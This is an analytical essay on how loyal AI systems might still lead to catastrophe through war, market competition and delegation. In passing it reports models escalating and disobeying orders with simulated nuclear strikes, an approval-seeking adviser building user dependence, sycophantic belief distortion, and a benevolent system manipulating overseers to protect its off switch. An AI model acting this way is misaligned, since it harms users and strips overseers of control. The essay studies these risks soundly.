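After two days of discussion, Herd changed the second step. The danger now seemed so obvious that the first groups to control AGI would probably try to stop the others, even at considerable risk. This revised step matters most under the working version, because the motive can be fear alone. A government might sabotage its rivals' AI projects only because it isn't sure what they will do, and the sabotage could escalate to nuclear war. If the sabotage succeeded, the government could control everyone else for good.

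Herd hopes leaders will see the danger and agree on a moratorium, which their AGIs would help enforce. Herd also thinks humanity could survive for a while, though not indefinitely, if no more than a handful of governments had superintelligent AI. The nuclear standoff has lasted so far, but it involves only nine states.

### Wars that start by mistake

So far, leaders have chosen war out of fear. In Andrew Critch's "Flash War" story, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), nobody intends to start a war. Two countries each build an AI system to watch foreign arsenals, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to respond automatically to any apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. A system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In the other version, humans monitor the system's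 output, under public instructions to retaliate in the same way. The system gives them false information, they retaliate as instructed, and the war again kills everyone.

Critch accepts that someone could call this an accident, and that more reliable detection would make it less likely. But a false alarm can kill everyone only if both countries have already threatened to do so. Critch therefore also sees it as a structural danger, caused by distrust and the lack of any way to de-escalate.

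Human control over retaliation is safer than it looks in theory, because people can recognize false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it false. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years on average, and a human catches 99% of them. The chance of an accidental war is then about 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. If retaliation is automatic, every false alarm starts a war, and the chance of one within ten years is about 65%.

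With figures like those, an honest and competent system would warn its principal that automatic retaliation would probably kill everyone within decades. No government that wanted to survive would switch on automatic retaliation after that warning. The automatic version of the story can happen under the working version only if the system malfunctions and also badly misjudges how often it malfunctions, or if the leaders ignore its warning.

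Jesse Clifton and Carl Shulman, who have both written about AI risk, argued about this in the comments on Critch's post. Shulman thought the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned AI advisers, but probably wouldn't. Clifton offered a version of Flash War in which nobody knowingly takes such a risk and everyone does what seems best for their own side. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems commit themselves to hair-trigger retaliation, tell the leaders so, and persuade them in good faith that this is the safest strategy. When something triggers the commitments, the war moves too fast for the leaders to step in, or they think their best chance is to leave the AI in charge.

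Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction shouldn't be terrible at forecasting where that might lead. Shulman accepted that bargaining could break down and lead to mutual destruction, but thought this shouldn't be much of a surprise, because the systems should have given realistic odds beforehand.

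Clifton replied that leaders might see AI outperform humans in many fields and assume it does so in war too. Competition could push them to deploy it before anyone had checked whether that was true. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might not dare to during a war, when a pause could put them at a decisive disadvantage.

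Militaries face real pressure to delegate decisions to machines. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said that militaries don't necessarily want to take humans out of the loop, but that competition may force them to. He quoted Bob Work, the former defence official, who wondered how the United States should respond to rivals whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, already uses AI to help commanders interpret information more quickly. Fujimoto and Benz note that one of the plan's five priorities is to bring in nuclear command and communications. This is still far from letting a machine decide to launch.

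Much depends on whether an AI that is good at fighting would also be good at forecasting escalation. Shulman's view seems right for systems that are far more capable than humans at nearly everything. But forecasters learn from feedback, and no two states with AI-run arsenals have ever fought a nuclear war. A system could have an excellent record on logistics, targeting and cyber defence, while its predictions of how a frightened rival would react were still mostly guesswork. Even an honest system might not warn its users of this, because it might not detect how uncertain those predictions were.

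Good forecasts wouldn't remove the first-strike problem described earlier, either, because unlike Flash War, it doesn't require bad judgement. If the true chance of an attack is 15% and the threshold for striking first is one in nine (about 11%), an honest and well-calibrated adviser has to tell its government that striking first is the better option. The adviser on the other side may be giving the same advice for the same reason.

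### How language models behave in war games

Fujimoto and Benz summarise two experiments that give some evidence about language models' judgement in a crisis. In one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) told five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for different countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. Some simulations included invasions or cyberattacks. All five models showed statistically significant escalation early on, and in some runs it was sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

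Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. Some took catastrophic actions or deceived without being told to, and better reasoning didn't fix the problem. Some also disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

The test excludes the disobedient strikes, because a system that launches against orders is misaligned by almost any definition. The escalation in the earlier study is more relevant, because the models were playing leaders rather than disobeying them, and it is easier to read as poor judgement than as bad intent. It gives Clifton's story some support by suggesting that a model can be good at many things and still handle a crisis badly. The finding on reasoning also supports the story, because it counts against the hope that smarter systems will automatically be more careful.

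But the support is weak. All of these models are now several generations old. A model in a game may also be imitating fiction about nuclear crises, with no real leaders to serve and nothing real at stake. And a model that chooses to escalate may still have foreseen the result. To test Shulman's claim, researchers would have to have a system forecast how a crisis will unfold, check whether its odds are right, and see whether people who receive the forecast still hand over control.

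### War under the working version

States that want no war could still fight a catastrophic one under the working version, most plausibly because they fear a first strike. This requires weapons that favor whoever attacks first and leaders who can't convince each other that they will wait, but not a malicious ruler, a disobedient machine or even a bad forecast. Honest advisers or treaties that AI helps to enforce might reassure the leaders, but the supposition doesn't guarantee this.

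The other routes depend on more assumptions. Herd's original argument needs a vicious actor for its final step, though the version in which a frightened government acts first does not. Flash War requires AI systems that are trusted with decisions that could cause annihilation and are badly wrong about the risk. That is possible, but it becomes harder to believe as the systems become more capable.

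A nuclear war could kill billions of people without ending civilisation for good, in which case it wouldn't count as a catastrophe in the sense used here. Critch also imagines a slower war that clearly would count, in which both sides reluctantly keep building deadlier robots until nobody is left. Only the danger that AI adds should be attributed to it. AI can add danger by making hidden weapons easier to find, shifting power faster than states can adjust, or taking decisions away from people like Petrov.

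## Could market competition drive people out when every AI system serves its owner?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes both Critch's Flash War and a slower story, which Critch calls the "production web", where nobody fights. In it, companies automate to keep up with one another, and the economy they create gradually uses up what humans need to live.

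### How the production web grows

The story begins with software that helps managers by analysing a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommending more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job, including settling conflicts between staff, and some companies even automate the chief executive's job. Companies that hold back start to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

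Highly automated companies can close deals faster, and they trade more and more with each other. Some supply materials, property, construction and power, and others have robots that can build almost anything. Eventually the group needs nothing from outside. One company develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years most of the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

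At first people do very well, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But human-run banks are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to track their activity. Board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The courts can do little, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are getting low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are endangering human survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down, and their facilities are too well defended. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't, slowly run out.

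*TASRA* (2023), by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, explains why it matters that the companies form a closed loop. A company that needs human workers and customers has a commercial reason to keep people alive and well. It loses that reason once automated companies do all the producing and buying.

### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

Critch tells the story in several ways. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up. The fastest version takes only a couple of years, and self-running organisations win people over with free houses, cars and yachts. They also send armed drones to some heads of state, which is hard to reconcile with any idea of alignment. The order of events differs between versions, but they all end the same way.

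Critch argues that the same pressure to produce is at work in all of them, and calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. In the production web, competition pushes a company that slows down to catch up, since it loses business to one that doesn't. Fixing or closing a single company would therefore change little.

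That makes the danger structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent standard. But Critch points out that some agent-agnostic processes are good for people, such as a well-designed market in which regulators compete to find better solutions.

But a process that continues when one participant changes may stop when all of them do. If every walker decides to go home, nobody reaches the restaurant. The residual-risk test changes every AI system at once, so the robustness of the production web doesn't show that it would pass the test. Critch accepts that giving all the agents strong preferences against human extinction would be one natural remedy, and also recommends easing the competitive pressure.

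In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander told an older version of this story, along with the beginnings of an objection. He imagined a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to get steel. The two could trade until they had covered the universe in steel and robots that nobody wanted. But Alexander doubted that anyone would set this up on purpose. The first companies had to sell to humans, the next ones to those companies, and so on, so all demand traces back to people. Ownership does too, because somebody had to fund the first company.

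A loop could still form by accident. Alexander mentions two pricing algorithms that drove the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. A hundred layers of companies might also separate a mine from the people it ultimately serves, with each layer slightly distorting what the next one wants. If each layer preserved 99% of the original purpose, about 37% would be left after a hundred. The working version allows errors like these, but the people at the end of the chain can see whether they are getting anything for their money. If they aren't, the systems that serve them have a reason to find out why.

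### Which decision starves the owners?

Christiano's main objection to Critch was roughly that if every company serves its shareholders, the proceeds still belong to those shareholders. The machines may well put nearly everything they make into more machines, but that investment doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds.

Suppose an automated company can either pay a dividend or build another factory. A system that serves its shareholders will often build the factory, because that will make them richer later. If food then becomes scarce, the shareholders will want some of their money to buy it. They would starve only if the system refused to pay them, or had allowed control of the money to be lost without telling them. Either would be misalignment under the working version. Christiano also asked why machines that can secure electricity and build factories wouldn't work as hard to provide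 food and oxygen if the people they serve were desperate for them.

Critch's answer was the loosened supervision described earlier. Owners could lose control this way, but only if they knowingly accept the loss or their systems hide it from them. Competition for customers doesn't by itself cause either.

Another participant questioned whether companies try to benefit their shareholders even now. Companies try to raise the share price, and doing so can hurt shareholders, who also breathe the air and live near the factories. Alexander gave the extreme example of a company that kills its shareholders to maximise "shareholder value". In *TASRA*, the companies pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which they learned by imitating human business leaders. These are all serious dangers in a world with badly designed AI, but they are forms of the King Midas problem, which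 the working version excludes, since no informed shareholder would choose to die for a higher share price.

### What it costs to keep spending on people

Critch also argued that owners who want resources only in order to get more resources will tend to outgrow owners who spend part of their wealth on living well. Over time, the first kind would own the economy, even if every AI system were perfectly loyal.

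Christiano agreed that this would happen but thought it would be extremely slow. Suppose everyone earns the same return, and each person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income they save. Suppose also that the average saver saves 99% of their income and the economy grows 10,000-fold. Someone who saves a share *s* then becomes 10,000 to the power *s*/0.99 times richer, so their share of the world's wealth is multiplied by 10,000 to the power (*s*/0.99 − 1).

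| Share of income saved | Growth in own wealth | Share of world wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | about 69% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | about 1% |
| 25% | about 10-fold | about 0.1% |

Christiano said that the share of the 95% saver in his example would fall by about half. On this model it falls by less than a third, and the economy would have to grow about 28-million-fold to halve it. The error made his case look weaker than it was.

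The lower rows show that people who spend more of their income lose more of their share. Christiano put today's global savings rate at about 25%, and a person who kept saving at that rate would lose 99.9% of their share while becoming ten times richer. But it would be odd to keep spending three-quarters of a rapidly growing income. Suppose instead that a household lives off its investments, spends 75% of its income today, and never raises its spending. Three-quarters of its original wealth covers that spending indefinitely, and the remaining quarter grows as fast as the wealth of a rival who saves everything. By the time the rival is 10,000 times richer, the household is about 2,500 times richer. Its share relative to the rival's has fallen to about a quarter of what it was, and stays there.

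Keeping people in comfort is therefore more like a single large payment than a permanent handicap. The expense also becomes trivial as the economy grows. If people kept consuming as much as the world produces today, they would use 0.01% of the output of an economy 10,000 times larger. Taxes would further slow the savers' gains because, as Christiano pointed out, taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than these differences in saving move in the other direction.

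The calculation assumes that everyone earns the same return, which may be false if the largest investors get the best opportunities. It also covers only people who own capital to begin with.

### When a smaller share is dangerous

Meeting most needs depends on absolute wealth. Someone who becomes 105 times richer can afford more medicine, better housing and more factory-grown food, however rich other people become.

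Things that nobody can make more of, such as land, are different. If land prices rise 10,000-fold along with total wealth, the 50% saver can buy only about 1% as much land as before. A family that owns its farm can ignore the price as long as the law protects its property, but a family that rents may have to outbid data centre operators. This is probably the strongest argument that AI systems that serve their owners could drive people out through ordinary trade, though land would have to be severely scarce to threaten the survival of tenants whose wealth had also grown a hundredfold.

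A country's share of the world economy also matters in war, because its ability to defend itself depends on its strength relative to its rivals. If its share fell to a hundredth of the old level, it might be rich but defenceless. Christiano named war between high-saving and low-saving blocs as one of the most obvious ways this kind of competition could do harm, along with a race into space in which nobody's property was secure. In both cases the market only weakens one side, and someone still has to attack that side or seize its property. A country afraid of this could save more, though its citizens would live less comfortably, and the table suggests that a 95% saver would remain a formidable power.

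### Would a power-maximising subculture win?

Critch accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought that the early period could decide the outcome. In one scenario, two cultures, A and B, both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares more about efficiency and power. The change is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to meet and agree on limits. The subculture makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders can't control the subculture, and B allows a similar one to grow so that it can keep up. The AI systems do what their users want throughout, but more and more of those users care little about what happens to humanity.

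Critch argued that the advantages in this story, though each is small, add up. They do, but the total depends on how small they are. If A's growth rate is 5% higher than B's, then by the time B has grown 10,000-fold, A's size relative to B will have grown by a factor of about 1.6. If A's growth rate is 20% higher, the factor is about 6.3. The smaller gap would worry B's generals, while the larger one might let A dictate terms.

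Christiano asked where any such advantage would come from. People who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future and use the same business methods. If the subculture gets ahead by using AI that is quick to build but disloyal, that is misalignment. If it gets ahead by saving more, its advantage is the small one in the table.

Critch replied that people in B who wanted more influence would often find it easiest to copy the subculture or invest in it. This would explain how the subculture spreads once it is ahead but, as Christiano pointed out, not how it got ahead.

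A better candidate came from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, who had suggested that groups with uniform values might coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. For example, researchers who all want the same thing can share their results freely, while those with different goals waste effort bargaining over access. Critch thought this was an important part of the production web. He expected the most productive parts of each culture to get good at cooperating with each other and eventually overwhelm the cultures they came from.

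Christiano didn't think the companies in the story would behave that way, because they compete for profit. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese manufacturers for nothing would lose out to one that charged for them. Critch said that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but two companies whose owners care about their grandchildren could make the same deal. The argument works only if power-maximisers are better at bargaining than everybody else, and Critch didn't give an example in which they are. The discussion ended without agreement.

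The working version also removes Critch's supposition that the subculture would have an incentive to trick B into thinking it wasn't going to take over. Such deception would be misuse, so only people who simply like efficient companies and don't think hard about the consequences remain in the story.

A culture that insisted on human approval for every decision could be at a real disadvantage, because waiting for approval would constantly slow it down. But the disadvantage comes from keeping humans involved in running things, and a culture can stop doing that while still spending its wealth on people.

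### People who would accept extinction

Critch's more recent argument depends less on subtle cultural drift. In the discussion of the 2024 post *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch put the chance of human extinction from early loss of control over AI at about 35%, and gave an additional 50% to extinction through "industrial dehumanization". In this scenario, the industries needed to sustain an economy without humans are gradually automated, and humans then die out from pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination. Critch thought the main driver would be people who accept AI as humanity's successor, and expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the process as it happened.

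Some of these people would want humanity to end, and the test excludes them as malicious. It does not exclude others who would be short-sighted or care more about their own projects. It is unclear whether so few people could impose this on everyone else. One commenter observed that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power.

Suppose that people who would tolerate extinction own 5% of the world's wealth. To draw level with the other 95%, their wealth has to grow 19 times as much as the majority's. If the majority's wealth grows 10,000-fold, the minority's has to grow at a rate about a third higher for the whole period. In the savings model, that could happen if the minority saved all its income and the majority saved only about three-quarters, which is still three times today's rate. So the minority could catch up in principle.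 But the majority would be richer until the very end and would have armies, courts and tax collectors, so the minority could catch up only if the majority didn't use them to stop it.

### Damage to what everyone shares

In the cases so far, the owners have been safe because they would lose out only if somebody made a decision that harmed them. When resources are shared, everyone can end up worse off even if each system makes the right decision for its own owner.

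Suppose there are 100 owners, and each can build a factory that earns them 5. Each factory also does 10 worth of damage to the air, which falls equally on all 100 owners, so each loses 0.1. An owner who builds gains 5 and loses 0.1 from their own factory, so building leaves them 4.9 better off whatever the others do. But if all 100 build, each earns 5 and suffers 100 × 0.1 = 10 in damage, a net loss of 5, so they would all have been better off if nobody had built.

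The decision to build answers Christiano's question about which aligned decision hurts the shareholders. An honest system would tell its owner that the factory is a good investment, that everyone else's system is giving the same advice, and that the owner would do even better under a binding limit on all 100. The owner might then both build the factory and campaign for the limit. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 100 players, so holding back alone isn't worthwhile even for a better-informed owner.

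The damage could be large enough to kill people, as waste heat illustrates. Humanity uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the sun. If energy use grew 10,000-fold along with the economy, it would release 200,000 terawatts, more than the Earth absorbs from the sun. That would make most or all of the planet uninhabitable, killing even the 50% saver who had become 105 times richer. Even a hundredfold increase in energy use would warm the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

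These figures assume that energy use grows as fast as the economy, that industry stays on Earth, and that the power comes from something like nuclear fusion. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, and a richer economy might need much less energy per unit of output. Water and farmland could run short after far less growth, though people with plenty of energy can desalinate seawater and grow food indoors. Oxygen seems the least likely of Critch's examples to run out, because the atmosphere holds so much of it.

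Christiano considered whether keeping the environment habitable might become very expensive relative to the size of the economy, and found no version of this plausible. But even a protection that costs only 1% of world output can fail, just as one that costs half can, if nobody gains by holding back alone.

### What regulation would have to fail?

Governments exist partly to impose such limits, so a catastrophe requires them to fail and keep failing as the damage becomes obvious.

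In one version of Critch's story, governments do try to regulate the automated companies. They demand detailed reports from the companies and their banks, but some countries offer looser rules to attract business. Those countries boom, and stricter ones either relax their rules or lose importance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* retells the story with tax incentives. Automated companies are attractive because they bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. When a country with raw materials regulates them, they leave or stop trading with it, and voters blame their politicians for the lost jobs and taxes.

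How much this matters depends on the resource. Farmland and most fresh water lie within national borders, and a mine can't move abroad. A country that protects its own land and water may become poorer than its neighbours, but it can still feed its people. For humanity to die out this way, every country would have to give in, or stronger countries would have to overrun the ones that didn't. Air and temperature are harder to protect, because a country can limit its own emissions and still suffer from the pollution and heat that others release. A few large economies that refused to cooperate could therefore ruin the planet for everyone.

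*Ascended Economy?* raises the possibility of companies that no government can control. Alexander's example is a ride-hailing app that runs itself, takes payment in Bitcoin and rewards anyone who lends it computing power. To shut it down, a government might have to arrest every driver and passenger. Software like that is hard to regulate because it has little physical presence. But an industry large enough to heat the planet or drain its rivers needs power stations, mines and factories, which inspectors can find and governments can shut down.

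Regulators would also know more if every AI system served its owner. A company's system may help it hide pollution from the state, but the state has its own systems and can measure a river's temperature without the company's help. Officials would have much less excuse for ignorance than in Critch's story, where they can't work out how the companies produce so much. Shulman argued that governments whose own AI warned them of approaching extinction would use their power to prevent it.

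Governments might understand the danger and still wait too long. Critch imagines that shutting down the production web would by then mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them for survival. Some damage would also persist after a shutdown. Waste heat would stop building up soon after the power stations closed, but a depleted aquifer can take thousands of years to refill. Critch proposes keeping industries that serve humans, such as healthcare and farming, rich enough to defend human interests politically. A commenter on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* asked how these industries could keep that influence without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that, almost by definition, humans must keep some of that power to avoid extinction.

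### Competition under the working version

If every AI system serves its owner, competition between companies probably wouldn't drive out the people who own them. Critch never identified a decision by which a loyal system would starve its shareholders, and supporting them costs too little for rivals to win just by spending less on their own. If owners become dangerously weak and die, the likely cause is war.

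Damage to shared resources is an exception, because it can happen even when AI systems are loyal, their owners are informed and nobody is malicious. It would require very rapid growth on Earth, and the largest economies would have to fail for years to agree on limits that would benefit them all. They have a poor record on climate change, where the harm is slow and falls partly on other people. They might do better against a threat that would soon kill their own leaders, but even under these assumptions they could start too late.

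## Could owners lose control by delegating to AI systems that obey them?

Shareholders in automated companies are fairly safe from market competition as long as they can still direct the companies. Critch doubts that they always could, and thinks owners might gradually give up control, for good commercial reasons, to systems that follow every instruction.

### The automated chief executive

In the discussion of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes a company whose automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board. The directors' corrections at these meetings keep its decisions closer to what they want, but the meetings slow the company down, and rivals that hold fewer of them get ahead. The directors therefore tell the system to act without checking with them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes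 less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". The competing companies' boards never agree to slow down together, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle.

Critch considers this system highly aligned with the board, because the board asked it to go faster. As it speeds up, it makes more compromises that the directors would rather have avoided. They approve each step, but the company ends up far from what they wanted.

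Christiano thought the system was misaligned. In his view, an assistant is misaligned if it takes your property and won't return it when you ask, and you can prevent this only by checking on it so often that it can't work quickly. It is also misaligned if it does good things only when you can check, while understanding that its other actions will lead to your death. Christiano thought a company would get a system like this if it used existing machine learning without any progress on alignment.

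The participant who attributed this dispute to how much effort it takes to correct such a system guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as systems become more capable. The participant also guessed that Critch expects check-ins to stay fairly easy, but thinks even easy check-ins will eventually be too slow for the market.

An invented example shows what happens if Critch is right about the cost. Suppose each check-in costs a company $100,000 in delays. Between check-ins, the system's information about what the directors want goes out of date, and it makes mistakes. The weekly cost of these mistakes starts at zero after each check-in and rises by $2,000 every week. The cheapest schedule is then a check-in every ten weeks, which costs an average of $10,000 a week in delays and another $10,000 in mistakes. If faster rivals make delays four times as expensive, the cheapest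 interval doubles to twenty weeks. The directors are worse off, but each check-in still corrects the system. The best interval grows as delays become more expensive, but it is never infinite. The directors lose control permanently only if something stops the next check-in from working.

If the system stops the board from stepping back in by resisting correction, Christiano is right, because a board that says "go faster" isn't asking the system to ignore it from then on. Under the working version, the system is also misaligned if it foresees that the directors will be unable to step back in but warns them only that its decisions will get a little worse. Critch's chief executive gives only this milder warning, so either the system is misaligned or it didn't foresee the story's fatal ending.

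Some danger remains under the residual-risk test. Directors might take a step despite being told it is irreversible, or they and their AI system might both fail to realise that it is.

### Handing over decisions and getting them back

A company can have an AI system draft its contracts while a manager decides which ones to sign. If the system also signs them, the company has delegated the decision as well as the drafting, but the manager can still cancel the arrangement. The manager loses that option if, for example, only the system can run the company's factories and a week's stoppage would bankrupt it. Similarly, a person who grants a power of attorney can ordinarily revoke it, but only while they are mentally capable of doing so.

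Google DeepMind has already delegated control of part of the computing power used to develop its next Gemini models to AI agents, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. But a lab that delegates control of its computers in this way can normally take it back.

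Tom Davidson, who researches risks from AI, argues that handing decisions to AI is not wrong in itself. He says humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and a well-aligned system could be much better on all these counts. Refusing to delegate could then be a grave mistake, like leaving big decisions to a ten-year-old. Davidson thinks delegation could even increase people's effective control, because more of what they want would happen.

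Davidson also sees no reason why competition would make owners give up their property. An owner can let AI systems earn as much as possible without supervision and still own the money. This is a good answer to part of Critch's story. If check-ins are too slow, a company can drop them and keep up with its rivals, provided the system still obeys when the owner eventually gives it an order.

The argument applies only to systems that are well aligned, and Davidson wants strong evidence of that before AI replaces people. The residual-risk test assumes it. A more basic objection is that people should govern themselves even if they do it badly, so delegation is a loss even when every decision turns out well. But the catastrophe in question is permanent disempowerment, and people who can take back decision-making at any time haven't suffered that.

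Delegation could become irreversible in several ways, most obviously if people forget how to do the work. With loyal systems this matters less than it seems to, because the directors can replace one AI system with another, and the old one will help with the changeover. They can direct work they can't do themselves, just as airline passengers can choose where to go without knowing how to fly. But the directors do need to know what they want and whether they are getting it. If they lose that ability, they can't give useful orders to any system.

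Events can also move too fast for anyone to step in. For example, leaders might not dare to pause an automated war. Or people may depend on a system so heavily that switching it off would cut off their food or electricity, although replacing it gradually could avoid this if there were time. Finally, people might give AI systems property of their own. The owners would then lose those assets, even if the systems had never disobeyed an order. Davidson thinks this might happen as people come to empathise with the systems they use, but doesn't think competition would push anyone to do it.

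### What people hand over today

The best data on everyday delegation come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest. The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who lets the AI judge whether they are a good person risks replacing their own values with the AI's.

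Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The graders found signs that beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

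Most of this isn't evidence of danger from aligned systems. The assistants distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing with users to please them, sometimes by confirming elaborate stories of persecution. A system that does this isn't honest with the person it serves, so the working version excludes it.

In the cases closest to Critch's story, users asked for romantic messages, including the exact wording and when to send them, and seem to have used them almost unchanged. The assistant did what these users asked. Some users who sent messages drafted by AI regretted it, and one phrase the researchers give is "it wasn't me". But a system that served what an informed user would want should have foreseen some of that regret, and a user who dislikes the result can write the next message without help. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. Someone who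 has GPS can still get where they want to go, even if they can no longer navigate by the stars.

Grading a week of conversations one at a time also can't show whether anyone has lost the ability to stop. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

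The ratings are more worrying, because users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. A developer who trains a system to win approval could therefore end up with one that encourages dependence. Similarly, in Davidson's best attempt at a story in which everyone loses power, people increasingly choose AI systems that play down what they are losing. That could happen in a real market, but the test's honesty requirement rules it out.

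Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk and wants approval. In each round the user follows the advice with probability ε, which measures reliance, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is how fast reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message encourages it. The adviser can give its most helpful answer, for which η is zero, or a slightly less useful one that builds dependence. The less useful answer earns less approval now. But users who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it more highly, so it earns more later.

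In Oberman's numerical example, reliance doesn't fade, and a message that builds dependence loses the adviser 0.1 in approval. The first such message raises a new user's reliance from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the approval the adviser gets in every later round. The adviser values each round's approval at 95% of the previous round's. If the relationship lasts 15 rounds, the later gains from that message are worth about 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds they are worth about 0.102, so the adviser benefits from encouraging dependence. If the relationship has no fixed end, then under the same formulas, the adviser builds dependence for 64 rounds, until the user follows it about 47% of the time. A more patient adviser, which values each round at 99% of the one before, continues until the user follows it about 90% of the time.

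This adviser is misaligned under the working version, since it encourages dependence to win approval rather than to help the user. In the example, it steers the user away from a difficult task they value and towards an easier one. The main result therefore shows how people could lose control through misalignment that is hard to see in any single message.

Two other points do apply to loyal systems. Oberman measures a person's power by what they can be sure of achieving whatever the adviser says. At 47% reliance, the user in the example can be sure of only 53% of what they could achieve alone. A benevolent adviser may leave them better off than ever, and the model includes that benefit, but they are more exposed if the adviser makes a mistake. People's skills may also fade from disuse, even without any bad incentive. The model leaves this out, and Oberman's two safeguards, a limit on the adviser's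 influence and a regular reset of the relationship, wouldn't bring the skills back.

### Would a benevolent system protect the off switch?

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a system with a correct goal could erode people's power to override it. Suppose its goal is for humanity to flourish. It can't achieve this by killing everyone. But people might switch it off for reasons that have little to do with human welfare, such as fear of lawsuits or political pressure, and that risk reduces how much it can expect to achieve. The system could reduce the risk by becoming indispensable or by influencing the people in charge of it, so that the off switch still works but nobody ever uses it.

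A system's concern for everyone's welfare may do little to stop it from manipulating its overseers, because there are so few of them. Suppose 1,000 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion. Even if manipulation destroyed all the overseers' welfare, total welfare would fall by one part in 8 million. If the manipulation let the system achieve an extra 0.1% of its goal, the gain would be 8,000 times the loss.

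Clark says this argument holds only if the system adds up welfare person by person, the harm is confined to the overseers, and the system expects no benefit from being corrected. The result changes if the system's goal forbids manipulation outright, or if everyone is worse off living under a power that nobody can effectively overrule. Manipulation also has to be worth the risk, since a failed attempt could get the system switched off. A system that people already have good reason to trust would gain little from manipulating them.

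The argument is strongest against the ideal version of alignment, in which every system serves humanity's considered interests. Unless those interests include self-government, people could flourish under such systems and still lose control permanently. The argument is weaker against the working version, in which each system serves its own principal honestly. Such a system can't manipulate its principal, and if it judges itself accurately, it has a reason to want people to catch its mistakes. Clark accepts that a system may prefer to keep oversight if it expects oversight to correct its errors.

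Indispensability is harder to dismiss, because a system can become indispensable just by doing its job well. Clark also distinguishes trust from capture. Overseers trust a system when they leave it alone because they can see that it behaves well, and they are captured when it distorts what they see. But even if a system honestly reports everything it does, its overseers may be unable to tell whether a report describes a mistake, and their decision to leave it alone is then uninformed.

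### What a way back is worth

Informed owners might also decide that keeping the power to take decisions back is too expensive. Suppose a company would earn 80 a year under human managers and 100 under an AI system (the figures are invented). Suppose also that there is a 2% chance the system has a hidden flaw, caused by error rather than disloyalty, that would reduce earnings to zero.

| Arrangement | Expected earnings over 100 years |
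|---|---|
| Human managers throughout | 8,000 |
| AI system, with no way back | 9,800 |
| AI system, with a return to human managers after one bad year | about 9,958 |

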